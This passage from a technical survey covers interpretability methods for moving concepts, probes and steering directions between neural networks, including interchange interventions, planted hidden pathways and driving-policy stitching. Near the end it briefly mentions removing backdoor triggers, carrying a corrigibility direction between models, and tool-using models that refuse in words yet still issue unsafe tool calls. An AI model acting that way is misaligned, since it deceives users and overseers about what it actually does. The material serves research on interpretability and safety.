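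Grant then compared the basic task with variants. In one, the network rounds the number of objects to the nearest multiple of three before answering. In another, it answers with the remainder after division by four. Swapping the count worked well between networks trained on the basic task, but less well between those networks and ones trained on the variants. All these networks have something one could call a count, but they don't all encode it the same way.

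A further experiment used GRUs trained on arithmetic, which track both a running total and the number of operations left. Swapping the count from the basic task with the number of operations left worked, but swapping it with the running total worked less well. Restricting the total to values from 1 to 10, the range of the other variable, improved the second result, but it was still worse than the first. Grant suggests that these networks represent a number differently when they count in steps than when they add and subtract.

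Networks A and B might both represent "distance from the machine", but A might use it to decide whether a person can reach the controls and B to estimate the person's size. This difference could affect a transferred specification, because two variables aren't interchangeable just because the same name suits both.

### Recurrent networks and transformers

The results of interchange interventions differed most clearly from similarity scores in a comparison of GRUs with two-layer transformers that solve the same task. Representational similarity analysis and centered kernel alignment both suggested some similarity between the networks' internal states, but swapping those states between the networks gave low interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

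In earlier experiments, Grant and colleagues replaced a transformer's entire latest state, after its first layer, with one from another sequence. A network that carries a running count in that state should continue as if it had received the other sequence. The transformers instead tended to follow the original sequence, because they recomputed the count from the earlier tokens at each step. Some transformers also relied partly on token positions, until the researchers added irrelevant tokens that broke the link between position and count.

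A low interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) doesn't prove that a network lacks the concept, because the concept may be in another layer, or the network may recompute it from information that the swap left unchanged. For such cases, Grant uses a stepwise version of the intervention that swaps at every position up to a chosen point.

The rotation can also be too restrictive. When the counting task used the same token for objects and responses, GRUs had low IIA for count and phase under a rotation, but more than 95% under a general invertible linear map. Grant and colleagues caution that these more flexible maps also fitted a different algorithm, which counts objects and responses separately. The result shows that one can control the network through a count, but it is weaker evidence that the network has a separate variable for that count.

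### Language models

Grant also fine-tuned copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on toxic or non-toxic text, then exchanged all the information that affected their output between pairs of models. Pairs of toxic models had higher IIA than mixed pairs, but pairs of non-toxic models did not have significantly higher IIA than mixed pairs.

The asymmetry makes the result hard to use as a test for toxicity. A low score against a known non-toxic model wouldn't show that a new model was toxic. The experiment also didn't isolate toxicity, so the higher scores could come from other features of the text. Grant presents the experiment as a proof of principle.

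Other researchers have inserted mapped activations into language models without first isolating a variable. In *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, Zhang and Xin (2026) fitted a linear map between two models of different sizes. The mapped activations pointed in nearly the same direction as the receiving model's own, with a cosine similarity of about 0.97. But replacing the receiving model's activations with them reduced the share of responses containing the right answer from an already low 8.8% to 0.3%. Correcting the overall size of the mapped activations raised the share only to 0.8%, whereas reinserting the receiving model's own activations left it at 8.8%.

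Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, found a similar gap. For three pairs of models, mapped activations identified the right question out of 20 in 45–50% of cases. When inserted during text generation, they shifted the output towards the right question for only one pair, in 7 of 30 trials (23.3%), compared with none in the control.

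A stricter test checks the map on values left out when it was fitted. Marincat (2026), in *Portable Semantics, Private Dialects*, trained groups of language models that solve arithmetic problems by passing lists of numbers, called packets, from one model to the next. Each packet carries a running value from 0 to 16. Marincat used nine of these values to fit maps between groups and the other eight to test them.

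Between groups that started from different random weights, a rotation fitted on nine values transferred those values with 88.9–100% accuracy, even at positions in the chain not used for fitting. On the other eight values it averaged 35.6%, compared with about 6% for guessing. None of the 26 directions between such groups passed the test, and more flexible maps did worse. Two groups with the same starting weights but a different order of training data could exchange packets perfectly without a map.

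The earlier argument about clusters may explain this, since fitting nine independent clusters does not determine the positions of the others. A high IIA on familiar values may then reflect nine separate correspondences instead of a shared way to represent numbers. Marincat's results come from one small arithmetic setting and don't rule out a better map.

### What the test requires

An interchange test needs a hypothesis about which variable the network uses and what values that variable can take. This hypothesis is easy to state for counting, where the algorithm is short, but harder for a concept such as "in danger", which may depend on posture, distance, movement and whether the machine is running. Transferring all behaviourally relevant information requires no specific hypothesis, but then the test can't show which concept the mapping preserved.

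The test also needs a correct answer for each swap. The engineers could film a standing worker and a fallen worker in the same place, then insert B's posture coordinates for the fallen worker into A's activations for the standing one. A's old probe should raise the alarm, while A's later layers should still recognise the same clothing and surroundings. Swapping the clothing coordinates instead should leave the alarm off. These other checks are needed because a swap that moved everything would also raise the alarm.

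Finally, the engineers must be able to read and overwrite activations in both networks. Access to B's outputs through a supplier's interface wouldn't be enough. If they can read but not overwrite one network's activations, they can still test swaps from that network into the other, but not the reverse.

### When one network can only be recorded

*Model Alignment Search* includes a variant for this last case. Grant had in mind comparisons with brains, whose activity researchers can often record but not overwrite. The factory engineers would have the same problem if the company had deleted A and kept only a log of its activations on old footage.

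The variant searches the recordings for an example of what a successful swap should produce. Suppose a swap should leave the recorded network with a count of five in the answering phase. The method finds a real recording with those values, called a counterfactual latent vector, and uses it as the target. If $h_{\text{new}}$ is the result of the swap and $h_{\text{CL}}$ the recording, the added loss is

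$$\tfrac12\lVert h_{\text{new}} - h_{\text{CL}}\rVert^2 - \tfrac12\cos\big(h_{\text{new}}, h_{\text{CL}}\big),$$

where the second term rewards vectors that point in the same direction. The method combines this with the usual behavioural loss for swaps into the network that researchers can alter.

Grant tested the variant on two GRUs, withholding the behavioural loss for swaps into one of them. Fitting the matrices only to the other network's behaviour gave low IIA for those swaps. Matching the recordings directly gave higher IIA, and the combined loss gave the highest. For swaps in the opposite direction, the combined loss did as well as the ordinary method, which had full access to both networks.

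These figures may be optimistic for a network that nobody can alter. Grant reported results from the training step with the highest IIA for swaps into the withheld network. Finding that step required running that network on the swapped activations, so engineers with only a log would have to choose a stopping point some other way. They could apply the old probe to the swapped activations, since it needs no other part of A, but they couldn't check whether A's later layers would have responded correctly. They would also need recordings of A's activations when a person was on the floor, and such cases are as scarce in the log as in the footage.

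## Interventions that give the right answer by the wrong mechanism

Suppose the engineers fit an alignment map to B, swap its posture coordinates between frames, and find that B's output changes as predicted in nearly every trial. B still may not use posture to decide whether someone is on the floor. The fitted map may perform a computation that B doesn't, or the swapped activations may trigger computations in B that never run on real footage.

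### Aligning a network with any algorithm

In distributed alignment search, the alignment map that gives each hypothesised variable its own coordinates is a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any invertible function. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without a limit on this function, one can align a network perfectly with any algorithm that gives the same answers. The theorem makes five assumptions:

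- The inputs are countable, which means that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Digital images and texts qualify.
- Different inputs give different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a spare neuron in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The second assumption can hold even if B gives the fallen worker and the dropped overalls almost the same activations, because the theorem requires only some difference, however small. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost surely meet this condition if one ignores rounding. They also ran 1.28 million inputs through a small trained network and found no two with identical activations.

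The proof builds something like a lookup table. Suppose the map turns B's activations for frame number $n$ into the coordinates $(n, n)$, and we call the first coordinate "posture" and the second "everything else". Putting the posture of frame 7 into frame 2 gives $(7, 2)$. No real frame has these coordinates, so we can choose which activations they stand for. If the algorithm's answer for this swap is "person on the floor", we choose any unused activations that make B's later layers give that answer. There are countably many swaps and uncountably many activations to choose from, so each swap can have its own activations and the map stays invertible. Every swap then gives the right answer, so IIA is 100%.

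In this construction, the "posture" coordinate is only a frame number. Sutter and colleagues call the result a form of extreme overfitting. The theorem does not guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data, or that a learned map would work on new frames.

### Untrained networks that pass the test

To find out what flexible maps learn in practice, Sutter and colleagues repeated the earlier experiment on judging whether two pairs of objects have the same relation. Their network had three layers of 16 neurons. They compared rotations with reversible neural networks, which are non-linear maps with an exact inverse.

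With rotations, the IIA for the two equality checks fell substantially at the third layer, which would suggest that the variables are easier to find in earlier layers. With the non-linear maps, IIA was nearly perfect at every layer, which removed this evidence about location. The most complex map reached an IIA above 80% on a network with random weights. As training went on, simpler maps reached higher scores.

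For the algorithm whose variable was the identity of the first object, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) stayed near 50% even with the non-linear map. The map scored over 99% on its training data when fitted on 1,000 examples, but when fitted on 1.28 million it never scored above 55%, even on its training data. It probably had too little capacity for the complicated function described in the proof.

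The second task was indirect object identification in Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. A sentence introduces two people, say Juana and Kristi, and then describes Kristi giving something to someone. The model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA.

Non-linear maps reached 100% IIA on randomly initialised models of every size. Only the two larger models learned the task in training, but the maps could also align the algorithm with the smaller models, though less accurately after training than before. The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map had nearly perfect IIA throughout training. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only later in training, and linear maps came close only once training was complete.

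Untrained networks don't solve the task, so the theorem doesn't cover them. But these experiments show that, in practice, a flexible map trained on the algorithm's answers can supply the missing computation itself. Stitching experiments use small maps for this reason.

The test swaps were new, but the names in them had also been used to fit the map. When Sutter and colleagues instead fitted the map on one set of names and tested it on another, IIA was low. An engineer who holds out only random swaps could therefore miss the problem. As in Marincat's arithmetic experiments, the test needs values that were not used to fit the map.

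### The case for linear maps

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger et al.) compares the theorem to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who held that under simple definitions of computation, the claim that a physical system implements a computation is trivial. Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but still keep unrestricted maps in their basic definition of implementation, because such a map lets an experimenter control the network in the way the algorithm describes.

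They deny that every such map explains the network's behaviour. People usually want an explanation to predict what a system will do on new inputs or after further training. If a child compares pairs of shapes and faces by judging whether each pair matches, we expect the child to be able to compare pairs of arrows too. A lookup table for old inputs gives us no basis for that kind of prediction.

Geiger and colleagues also say that the maps in the proof are contrived and that Sutter's team had difficulty learning them. This is fair for the algorithm based on the first object's identity, but in the other cases, maps learned from data reached high IIA even on random networks.

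Geiger and colleagues defend linear maps partly on empirical grounds. They knew of no causal variable in a pretrained large language model that required a non-linear map, and researchers have used linear maps to find variables for arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and other tasks. Linear maps have also helped to predict how a model behaves on altered versions of a task, such as comparing prices in a different currency. Another reason to expect linear encoding is mechanical, since later parts of the system can easily read a linearly encoded variable.

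Some small recurrent networks are exceptions. They store a sequence by encoding each symbol in a vector's direction and the symbol's position in the vector's size, and a linear map can't separate the two. Geiger and colleagues conclude that the right restriction may depend on the system and the task.

Sutter and colleagues also lean towards linear maps, because in their language model experiment the linear map's IIA followed the model's own performance most closely, but they say they cannot justify this formally. The linear map sometimes scored higher than the model, so it may have learned part of the task. The engineers should therefore fit the same kind of map, with the same number of coordinates, to an untrained copy of B. If the copy scores 80%, a score of 85% on B is weak evidence about what B learned.

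### A dormant direction

A rotation can also find a direction that controls the output through a route the network never uses. Suppose three coordinates in B matter:

- $h_1$ is 1 when a person is lying down, but no later layer uses it.
- $h_2$ is 0 on every real frame, but later layers would respond if it changed.
- $h_3$ is 1 when there is bright clothing near the floor.

B computes the score $s = 2h_2 + h_3$ and reports a person on the floor when $s > 0.5$. A standing worker gives $(0, 0, 0)$ and a score of 0. A fallen worker in bright clothing gives $(1, 0, 1)$ and a score of 1.

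Suppose the search for a posture variable settles on the direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. Swapping along $v$ gives

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + v\,\big(v\cdot(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})\big).$$

With the standing worker as base and the fallen worker as source, the swap gives $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$ and a score of 1. The reverse swap gives $(0.5, -0.5, 1)$ and a score of 0. The engineers predicted both scores, so IIA is 100%, although B never uses posture.

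Swapping either half of the direction alone has no effect, because $h_2$ is 0 in both frames and no later layer uses $h_1$. Swapping along the combined direction turns a difference in posture into a change in the dormant coordinate, $h_2$. On real footage, B relies on bright clothing, so it would report a person if someone dropped the overalls.

Makelov and colleagues (2024) showed that the kind of swap used by distributed alignment search can give the right answer by the wrong mechanism. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes the effect as an interaction between directions that don't affect behaviour and dormant directions that don't vary across inputs.

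Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues (2024) disputed the importance of this result. As Sutter and colleagues summarise the reply, such illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating swaps, and whether they count as illusions depends on one's definition of causality. The two sides also disagreed about how often the problem arises in practice. The example above doesn't show how often it arises, because its dormant coordinate was added on purpose.

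### Swaps that produce unnatural activations

Dormant directions matter because swaps can create activations that no input would produce. Stitching layers can do this too, but a swap can do it even when both sets of activations come from the same network. Suppose a network's natural activations for one class fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from $(1, 0)$ and the second from $(0, 1)$ gives $(1, 1)$, which lies outside the circle, about 1.41 from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that, with enough swaps, this happens for almost any shape other than a box whose sides line up with the swapped coordinates.

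Three common intervention methods all shifted activations away from the natural distribution. One adds the average difference between two classes to an activation vector, another replaces activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and the third is a version of distributed alignment search.

Such a shift is sometimes harmless. If the next layer multiplies activations by a matrix $W$, and $Wv = 0$, then

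$$W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh,$$

so adding $v$ changes nothing that the layer computes. A shift can also be harmless when later layers respond only to the sign of a coordinate and the swap changes its size.

Grant and colleagues call a shift pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural activations in that context. The swap may then produce the predicted answer for the wrong reason, or cause a change that appears only in other contexts. In one of their toy networks, a context signal should trigger a third answer only above 1, but after an intervention that seemed to work, the third answer appeared at 0.75. In the factory, a swap could work on daytime footage and fail at night.

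Whether a shift is harmful also depends on what the experiment is meant to show. An engineer who wants to know whether a direction can control B may not care how it does so, but the same experiment would be misleading evidence of how B normally works.

As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues added the loss from *Model Alignment Search* that pulls swapped activations towards natural examples with the right variable values. In a seven-billion-parameter language model, a small weight on this loss reduced the shift without lowering IIA. In a synthetic task, alignment maps fitted with a version of the loss also transferred better to classes left out of the fitting. But a smaller shift does not guarantee that the swap avoids hidden pathways, and Grant and colleagues had no general way to tell harmful shifts from harmless ones.

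### Planting hidden pathways

Liu and Chen (2026) made the question testable in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by adding hidden pathways to real language models. They used GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B, and ran 1,405,500 interventions across 928 configurations. In one task, the model chooses between "is" and "are" after a phrase such as "The keys near the cabinet", and in the other, between "he" and "she" for a person such as a king.

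Each planted unit looks at one direction $u$ in the input $x$ to a later layer and computes

$$a(x) = \max(0,\; u\cdot x - b).$$

Liu and Chen set $b$ slightly above the highest value of $u \cdot x$ on any benchmark prompt, so the unit is inactive on all of them and the model's answers don't change. An intervention that pushes $u \cdot x$ above $b$ activates the unit, and its output can then favour one of the two answers.

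The units were planted 24 at a time, in four versions. The first wrote directly to the model's output, the second drove one existing neuron, and the third spread its effect over 64 neurons. The fourth and hardest version spread its effect over 128 neurons and kept each neuron within its natural range, so that only the combination was unusual.

The researchers could switch the pathways off, so they knew which interventions depended on them. They counted an intervention as a wrong-mechanism success if it produced the predicted answer only when the pathways were on.

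#### Distance from natural activations

In Liu and Chen's tests, the distance between altered and natural activations was a poor guide to which interventions succeeded by the wrong mechanism. They measured the distance to the nearest natural example and the distance to a flat surface fitted to nearby examples (local principal component analysis). The AUROC for picking out wrong-mechanism successes was 0.21–0.46 on the gender task and at most 0.62 on the agreement task.

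A score below 0.5 means that the wrong-mechanism successes tended to look more natural than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change tip the decision, while the model's real mechanism often needs a larger one. The engineers could therefore increase the proportion of successes that use the wrong mechanism by discarding the swaps that look least natural. The energy detector that Balogh and Jelasity used on stitched networks also examines activations only at the join, so it may have a similar weakness, although Liu and Chen didn't test it.

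#### Clamping the later layers

Their alternative examines what happens after the intervention:

1. Run ordinary prompts and group them by the model's answer.
2. For each later neuron, record the range of its activity in each group, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end.
3. Perform the intervention and note the answer.
4. Repeat the intervention, but force every later neuron to stay within its range for that answer.
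5. Measure how much of the model's preference for the answer disappears.

Let $d$ be the difference between the scores of the two possible answers after the intervention, and $d_{\text{clamped}}$ the difference when the neurons are clamped. The test computes

$$\frac{\max\big(0,\; \operatorname{sign}(d)\,(d - d_{\text{clamped}})\big)}{\text{median of } |d| \text{ on ordinary prompts}}.$$

For example, if a swap gives a difference of 4, clamping changes it to −1, and the ordinary median is 5, then the result is (4 − (−1)) / 5 = 1. Clamping has removed as much as a typical prompt's entire preference. A shift that later layers ignore gives a result of 0, because there is nothing to clamp.

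In the factory example, a later neuron that responds only to $h_2$ would be inactive on every real frame. Clamping it to 0 would bring the score for the first swap back from 1 to 0, which would expose the false success.

When individual neurons left their natural range, the clamping test had an AUROC of 0.82–1.00 in every model among successful interventions. This result is less impressive for the units that write directly to the output, because clamping them to 0 is almost the same as switching them off, which is how Liu and Chen defined the correct label.

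The pathways that kept every neuron in range were a harder test. Liu and Chen also tried moving each layer's activations to the nearest natural pattern, derived from the 30 most similar ordinary runs with the same answer, before clamping. The table gives the AUROC among successful interventions for the in-range pathways only.

| Model and task | Distance to nearest natural example | Clamping | Clamping after moving to a natural pattern |
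|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, gender | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2, agreement | 0.37 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B, gender | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B, agreement | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B, gender | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-6.9B, agreement | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, gender | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, agreement | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

Moving to a natural pattern helped in most cases, but on the gender task in Qwen no method was reliably better than chance. That result is based on only six configurations, because few interventions in that setting gave the right answer by the wrong mechanism.

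### Training finds the shortcut

Liu and Chen ran distributed alignment search on models with planted pathways. On the gender task, pathways of the three more visible kinds supplied more than half of the preference for the answer in 81–100% of the search's successes. The search used in-range pathways in only 6–25% of successes.

On the agreement task, the share for the visible pathways was at most 7% in GPT-2, 17–26% in Pythia-1.4B, about 46% in Pythia-6.9B and 47–76% in Qwen. Liu and Chen attribute the low figure for GPT-2 to the strong natural signal for agreement. The search seems to use a hidden pathway when that is easier than using the model's own mechanism.

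The search was also barred from using the direction that worked in the unmodified model and the 32 directions in which activations varied most. On the gender task, the restricted search still succeeded on 8–26% of examples, and 76–100% of these successes relied mainly on the visible planted pathways.

In the unrestricted search on the gender task, adding a penalty for unusual activity in GPT-2's later layers cut the share of successes that relied on visible pathways from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty did not solve this problem in the restricted search, where the remaining successes on that task still came almost entirely from planted pathways.

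Stitching with task loss matching could use a receiver's hidden pathways in the same way. Engineers could add a similar penalty when they fit the map from B to A, but nobody appears to have tested this on stitching layers.

### How often unmodified models do this

Planted pathways show what can go wrong, but not how often. Liu and Chen therefore ran the clamping test on the four models without any planted pathways, adding indirect object identification as a third task for all but Pythia-1.4B. They counted a success as suspicious if clamping removed more than a typical prompt's preference. For the standard kinds of intervention, at most 0.8% of successes were suspicious for any task in any model.

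Restricted searches gave a similar result in most models. When Liu and Chen excluded only one main direction of variation and the known working direction, the search in Pythia-6.9B still succeeded on 24–33% of examples, but none of the 2,232 successes was suspicious. The genuine signal probably extends beyond the excluded directions, which is consistent with Wu's position.

The exception was the restricted search in Qwen at the last prompt token. When the search excluded one or four main directions, about 31% of successes on the agreement task were suspicious (49 of 154 and 47 of 155), as were 12–14% on the gender task (10 of 71 and 8 of 69). Copying the full activations at the same place produced no suspicious cases. Liu and Chen call the suspicious cases candidates because they can't confirm the mechanism without a planted pathway, and later layers may react to the clamping itself.

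The test found almost no suspicious cases elsewhere, but this is reassuring only about the kind of pathway it can detect. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold flagged 80–94% of wrong-mechanism successes when neurons left their natural range, but at most 2.6% when they stayed within it. The test also clamps neurons only at the last position in the text, so it could miss a pathway at an earlier position or one that runs through the model's attention layers.

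### What the engineers can conclude from a high IIA

Before the engineers rely on a high IIA for posture, they should restrict the map to a rotation, test it on postures and people left out of the fitting data, and compare its score with that of an untrained copy of B. They should then clamp B's later layers during the swaps.

Clamping requires ordinary frames with the same output, and frames with a person on the floor are scarce. If the engineers record each neuron's lowest and highest activity over $n$ independent frames, each neuron has a $2/(n+1)$ chance of falling outside its range on an ordinary new frame. With 300 frames and 4,000 neurons, about 27 neurons would be out of range on a typical new frame, even without a swap. With 20 frames, about 380 would be. The engineers should therefore also clamp B on new, unaltered frames of fallen workers. If B's answers weaken on those frames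 too, the ranges are too narrow for the test to be very informative.

If the swaps pass all these checks, the engineers have good evidence that the posture coordinates influence B's answer in the kinds of scene they tested, and that this influence does not depend on pushing single neurons outside their normal range. The influence could still depend on an unusual combination of activations that are each normal on their own.

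This matters less for an alarm that only reads B's posture coordinates, because it can't trigger a dormant pathway without altering B's activations. A rule that steers B by overwriting those coordinates might trigger one every time it acts. Even if the engineers care only that the rule works, they should test it at night and on other cameras, where the same change to B's activations could have a different effect.

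## Applied cases: driving policies, probes and steering directions moved to a new network

Researchers have already kept a working part of a real system while replacing the network it was built for. The closest case to the hypothetical factory comes from self-driving cars, where a company may want to change the cameras, or retrain the network that interprets their images, without retraining the network that drives.

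### Keeping a driving policy when perception changes

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, worked with a system in which a perception network condenses camera images and laser scans into a list of numbers, and a driving policy chooses actions from that list. They replaced the perception network, froze the policy and fitted a map between the two. Their hypothesis is that if both perception networks learned from similar labels, and both kept the information that driving needs, then a simple map can exist that makes the policy act much as before. In symbols, with old network $p_1$, new network $p_2$ and policy $\pi$,

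$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,d\big(\pi(T(p_2(o_2))),\ \pi(p_1(o_1))\big)\big] \le \eta,$$

where $o_1$ and $o_2$ are recordings of the same scene, $d$ measures the difference between two actions and $\eta$ is small. The condition is an average over ordinary scenes, so a policy that brakes too late for the rare child running into the road could still meet it.

Two kinds of map were tried, one affine and one convolutional. The affine map was fitted by direct matching on 2,048 pairs of activations. The convolutional map applies the same 32-by-32 matrix at every position and was trained for one pass through simulator data labelled with what lies where in the scene, as seen from above. Neither map was trained on driving actions.

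The driving test used one situation in the CARLA simulator, a right turn without traffic lights followed by a merge into dense traffic. The driving score is the share of the route completed, reduced by penalties for collisions, traffic violations and leaving the lane. With its original perception network, the policy scored 98.58.

| Change to the perception network | No map | Affine map | Convolutional map | Policy fine-tuned | Policy retrained |
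|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New random starting weights | 34.91 | 96.00 | 98.51 | 96.24 | 99.12 |
| Different cameras | 15.31 | 43.79 | 91.19 | 97.97 | 97.56 |
| Trained on real roads, used in the simulator | 34.76 | 35.63 | 89.88 | 31.35 | 35.10 |

After the change of cameras, the old policy with a convolutional map drove nearly as well as a retrained one. Fitting the map took 0.91 hours, while retraining took 22.18 hours.

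In the last row, the old policy did far better than the retrained one, probably because the map improved the perception network's output as well as translating it. The perception network was trained on real roads and performed very poorly on simulator images. Its overlap score, which measures how well predicted regions match the true ones, was 0.178, compared with 0.601 for a network trained in the simulator. The map, which was trained on simulator labels, raised the score to 0.499. Retraining the policy alone did not improve the perception network's output.

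Li and colleagues did not measure rare hazards separately or report collisions apart from other penalties, but their averages allow a rough estimate of the total penalties. After the change of cameras, the policy with the convolutional map completed 97.11% of the route but scored 91.19, so penalties lowered its score by about 6%. The retrained policy completed the whole route, and penalties lowered its score by about 2.4%. The extra penalties could be for drifting out of the lane or for hitting other cars, a difference that matters for safety.

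The study also doesn't show whether the policy still reacts to a pedestrian stepping out or debris on the road, since the merge tests neither. The overlap score averages over kinds of object, so reporting it separately for each kind would be an easy way to check for differences between subgroups.

### A hallucination probe across 42 pairs of models

*Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) presents MATCHA, which maps all the layers of one language model (the sender) to all the layers of another (the receiver). MATCHA takes the sender's activations at the last token of each prompt and, for each receiver layer, computes a weighted mixture of them across the sender's layers. A small non-linear network shared by all layers then converts the mixtures into the receiver's activations.

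They trained a map for each of the 42 ordered pairs of seven models, which had one to eight billion parameters. The training data were about a thousand general instructions, and the objective was the mean squared error of the reconstructed activations, so this is a form of direct matching. They applied one overall scale to each layer before computing the error, so directions with little variance still contribute little to it, which carries the risk described earlier.

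MATCHA reconstructed activations more accurately than the five other methods in the comparison, but its error depended much more on the receiver than on the sender. On validation prompts, the error was 0.03–0.04 with Qwen2.5-1.5B as the receiver and 0.16–0.19 with Llama-3.2-3B, regardless of which other model supplied the activations. A low error may therefore mainly reflect how easy the receiver's activations are to predict, rather than how much the two models have in common.

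In 81–85% of cases in the retrieval test, the mapped activations for a prompt were closer to the receiver's true activations for that prompt than to those for any other prompt in the test set. The map preserved neighbourhoods less well, keeping on average about three of a prompt's five nearest neighbours. Picking out one prompt from a varied collection is also easier than separating two that differ in a single important detail, as the worker and the overalls do.

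Sudakov and colleagues then trained linear probes on the receiver's activations to detect when a model was about to answer a trivia question wrongly, and applied the best one to activations mapped from the sender. The table compares this result with retrieval for maps from smaller to larger models.

| Method | Correct prompt retrieved | AUROC of the carried probe |
|---|---|---|
| MATCHA | 80.8% | 0.693 |
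| Same network, but each layer paired with one at the same relative depth | 68.6% | 0.664 |
| Optimal transport, which matches features by their activity | 3.7% | 0.652 |
| Linear regression between layers at the same relative depth | 62.7% | 0.601 |
| Layers weighted by centered kernel alignment | 56.7% | 0.597 |

Retrieval accuracy poorly predicted whether the probe would work. Optimal transport almost never retrieved the right prompt, yet the probe did better with it than with two methods that retrieved the right prompt more than half the time. A map can evidently keep the distinction a probe needs while losing most other information, and it should also be possible for a map to lose that distinction while keeping most of the rest.

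An AUROC of 0.69 alone doesn't measure how much the map lost, because a weak probe would score poorly even after a perfect translation. Measuring the loss also requires the old probe's score on its own model and the score of a new probe trained directly on the sender, as in the earlier audit of where a distinction disappears.

A hallucination probe also raises a problem that the factory alarm doesn't, because its correct output depends on which model is answering, whereas whether a person is lying on the floor is the same for both networks. Suppose the receiver can't correctly name the capital of Burkina Faso but the sender can. A perfect map would reproduce the receiver's activations for that question, so the probe would report an error that the sender is not going to make. Better reconstruction could therefore make the probe worse at predicting the sender's errors.

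### Agreement without recovery

In *NinaXander*, Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) joined two language models, the recurrent network RWKV and the transformer Pythia. The models were unusually easy to join because they split text into the same tokens and have the same number of layers and the same width.

For each model, the researchers trained an encoder that converts its activations into a shared space and a decoder that converts them back. They did not fit a direct map from one model to the other. The training loss penalised errors in reconstructing a model's activations from its own encoding, and differences between the two models' encodings of the same token. The training data were 2,075 short passages from Alpaca, a collection of instructions and responses.

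On new text of the same kind, the two encodings had a correlation of 0.901 after subtracting their averages. Without the subtraction, the correlation was 0.965, but much of that came from a constant component that is the same for every token. If a fraction $f$ of the encodings' squared length varies between tokens, then approximately

$$\rho_{\text{raw}} = (1-f) + f\rho_{\text{centred}} = 0.65 + 0.35 \times 0.901 = 0.965.$$

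An encoding of pure constants would have a raw correlation of 1 and contain no information about the text.

Recovery was much weaker than agreement. Decoding Pythia's activations from RWKV's encoding explained 55.9% of their variance, and decoding RWKV's activations from Pythia's encoding explained 59.0%. Even decoding a model's activations from its own encoding explained only about 70%. One reason agreement can exceed recovery is that the encoders can raise their agreement by dropping distinctions that only one model represents.

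The share of variance recovered did not predict behaviour well either. With RWKV first and Pythia second, it was 57.0% when the join came after five layers and 56.7% when it came after 25, but accuracy on school science questions fell from 59.6% to 47.0%. The share is an average over all directions, and it evidently missed something that Pythia's later layers required.

The best overall combination ran five layers of Pythia and then 27 of RWKV. It answered 62.2% of the science questions correctly, about the same as RWKV alone (61.8%) and below Pythia alone (65.3%). Its perplexity on Alpaca instructions was 3.85, compared with 3.42 for RWKV alone. The loss was clearest on Wikipedia articles, where its perplexity was 45.00, compared with 11.33 for RWKV alone. An affine map fitted on Wikipedia text lowered the combination's perplexity there to 21.73, so part of the loss probably came from fitting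 the original map only on instructions.

Kotama and colleagues claim only that a shared representation exists under favourable conditions, not that the two models have a common space of meanings. They transferred whole blocks of layers and tested general ability, so their results don't show whether a particular monitor would still work.

### Carrying a safety direction to a larger model

A steering direction is a vector that researchers add to a model's activations to make some behaviour more or less likely. To carry one to another model, they need to map only that vector. If the map is $T(a) = Wa + b$, the constant $b$ cancels, because a direction is a difference between two activations, and the carried direction is

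$$d_{\text{receiver}} = \frac{W d_{\text{sender}}}{\lVert W d_{\text{sender}}\rVert}.$$

The direction moves forward through the map. A probe moves backward, as in the earlier formula with $M^{\top}w$.

Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, learned maps mainly between smaller and larger models of the same series. According to Kotama and colleagues, one use of the maps was to remove backdoors, planted triggers that make a model produce unwanted output. Oozeer's team also tested the maps by replacing a layer's activations with mapped ones and letting the model generate text, a stricter test than adding a single vector. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) proposed the related *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* as a way to steer large models using small ones.

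In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) fitted a map between two models by least squares, using the vectors with which each model scores 100,000 possible next tokens instead of activations. They used the map to transfer steering directions for traits such as corrigibility, or willingness to accept correction, from Llama models with one and three billion parameters to one with eight billion. They report that directions transfer when the two models arrange these token vectors similarly. For the Llama models, they measured how far steering shifted the probability of one of two multiple-choice answers.

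Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) provide the most informative test for the factory problem in *PRISM*, because they fitted their maps without any examples of the behaviour they wanted to change. They studied language models that operate software through commands called tool calls. Such a model may refuse a harmful request in words but still issue the command that carries it out.

The procedure had four stages:

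1. They gave a small model 35 harmful scenarios in five languages, sampled four responses to each, and recorded the share $z_i$ that contained an unsafe tool call. They also recorded the activations $a_i$ just before the model answered.
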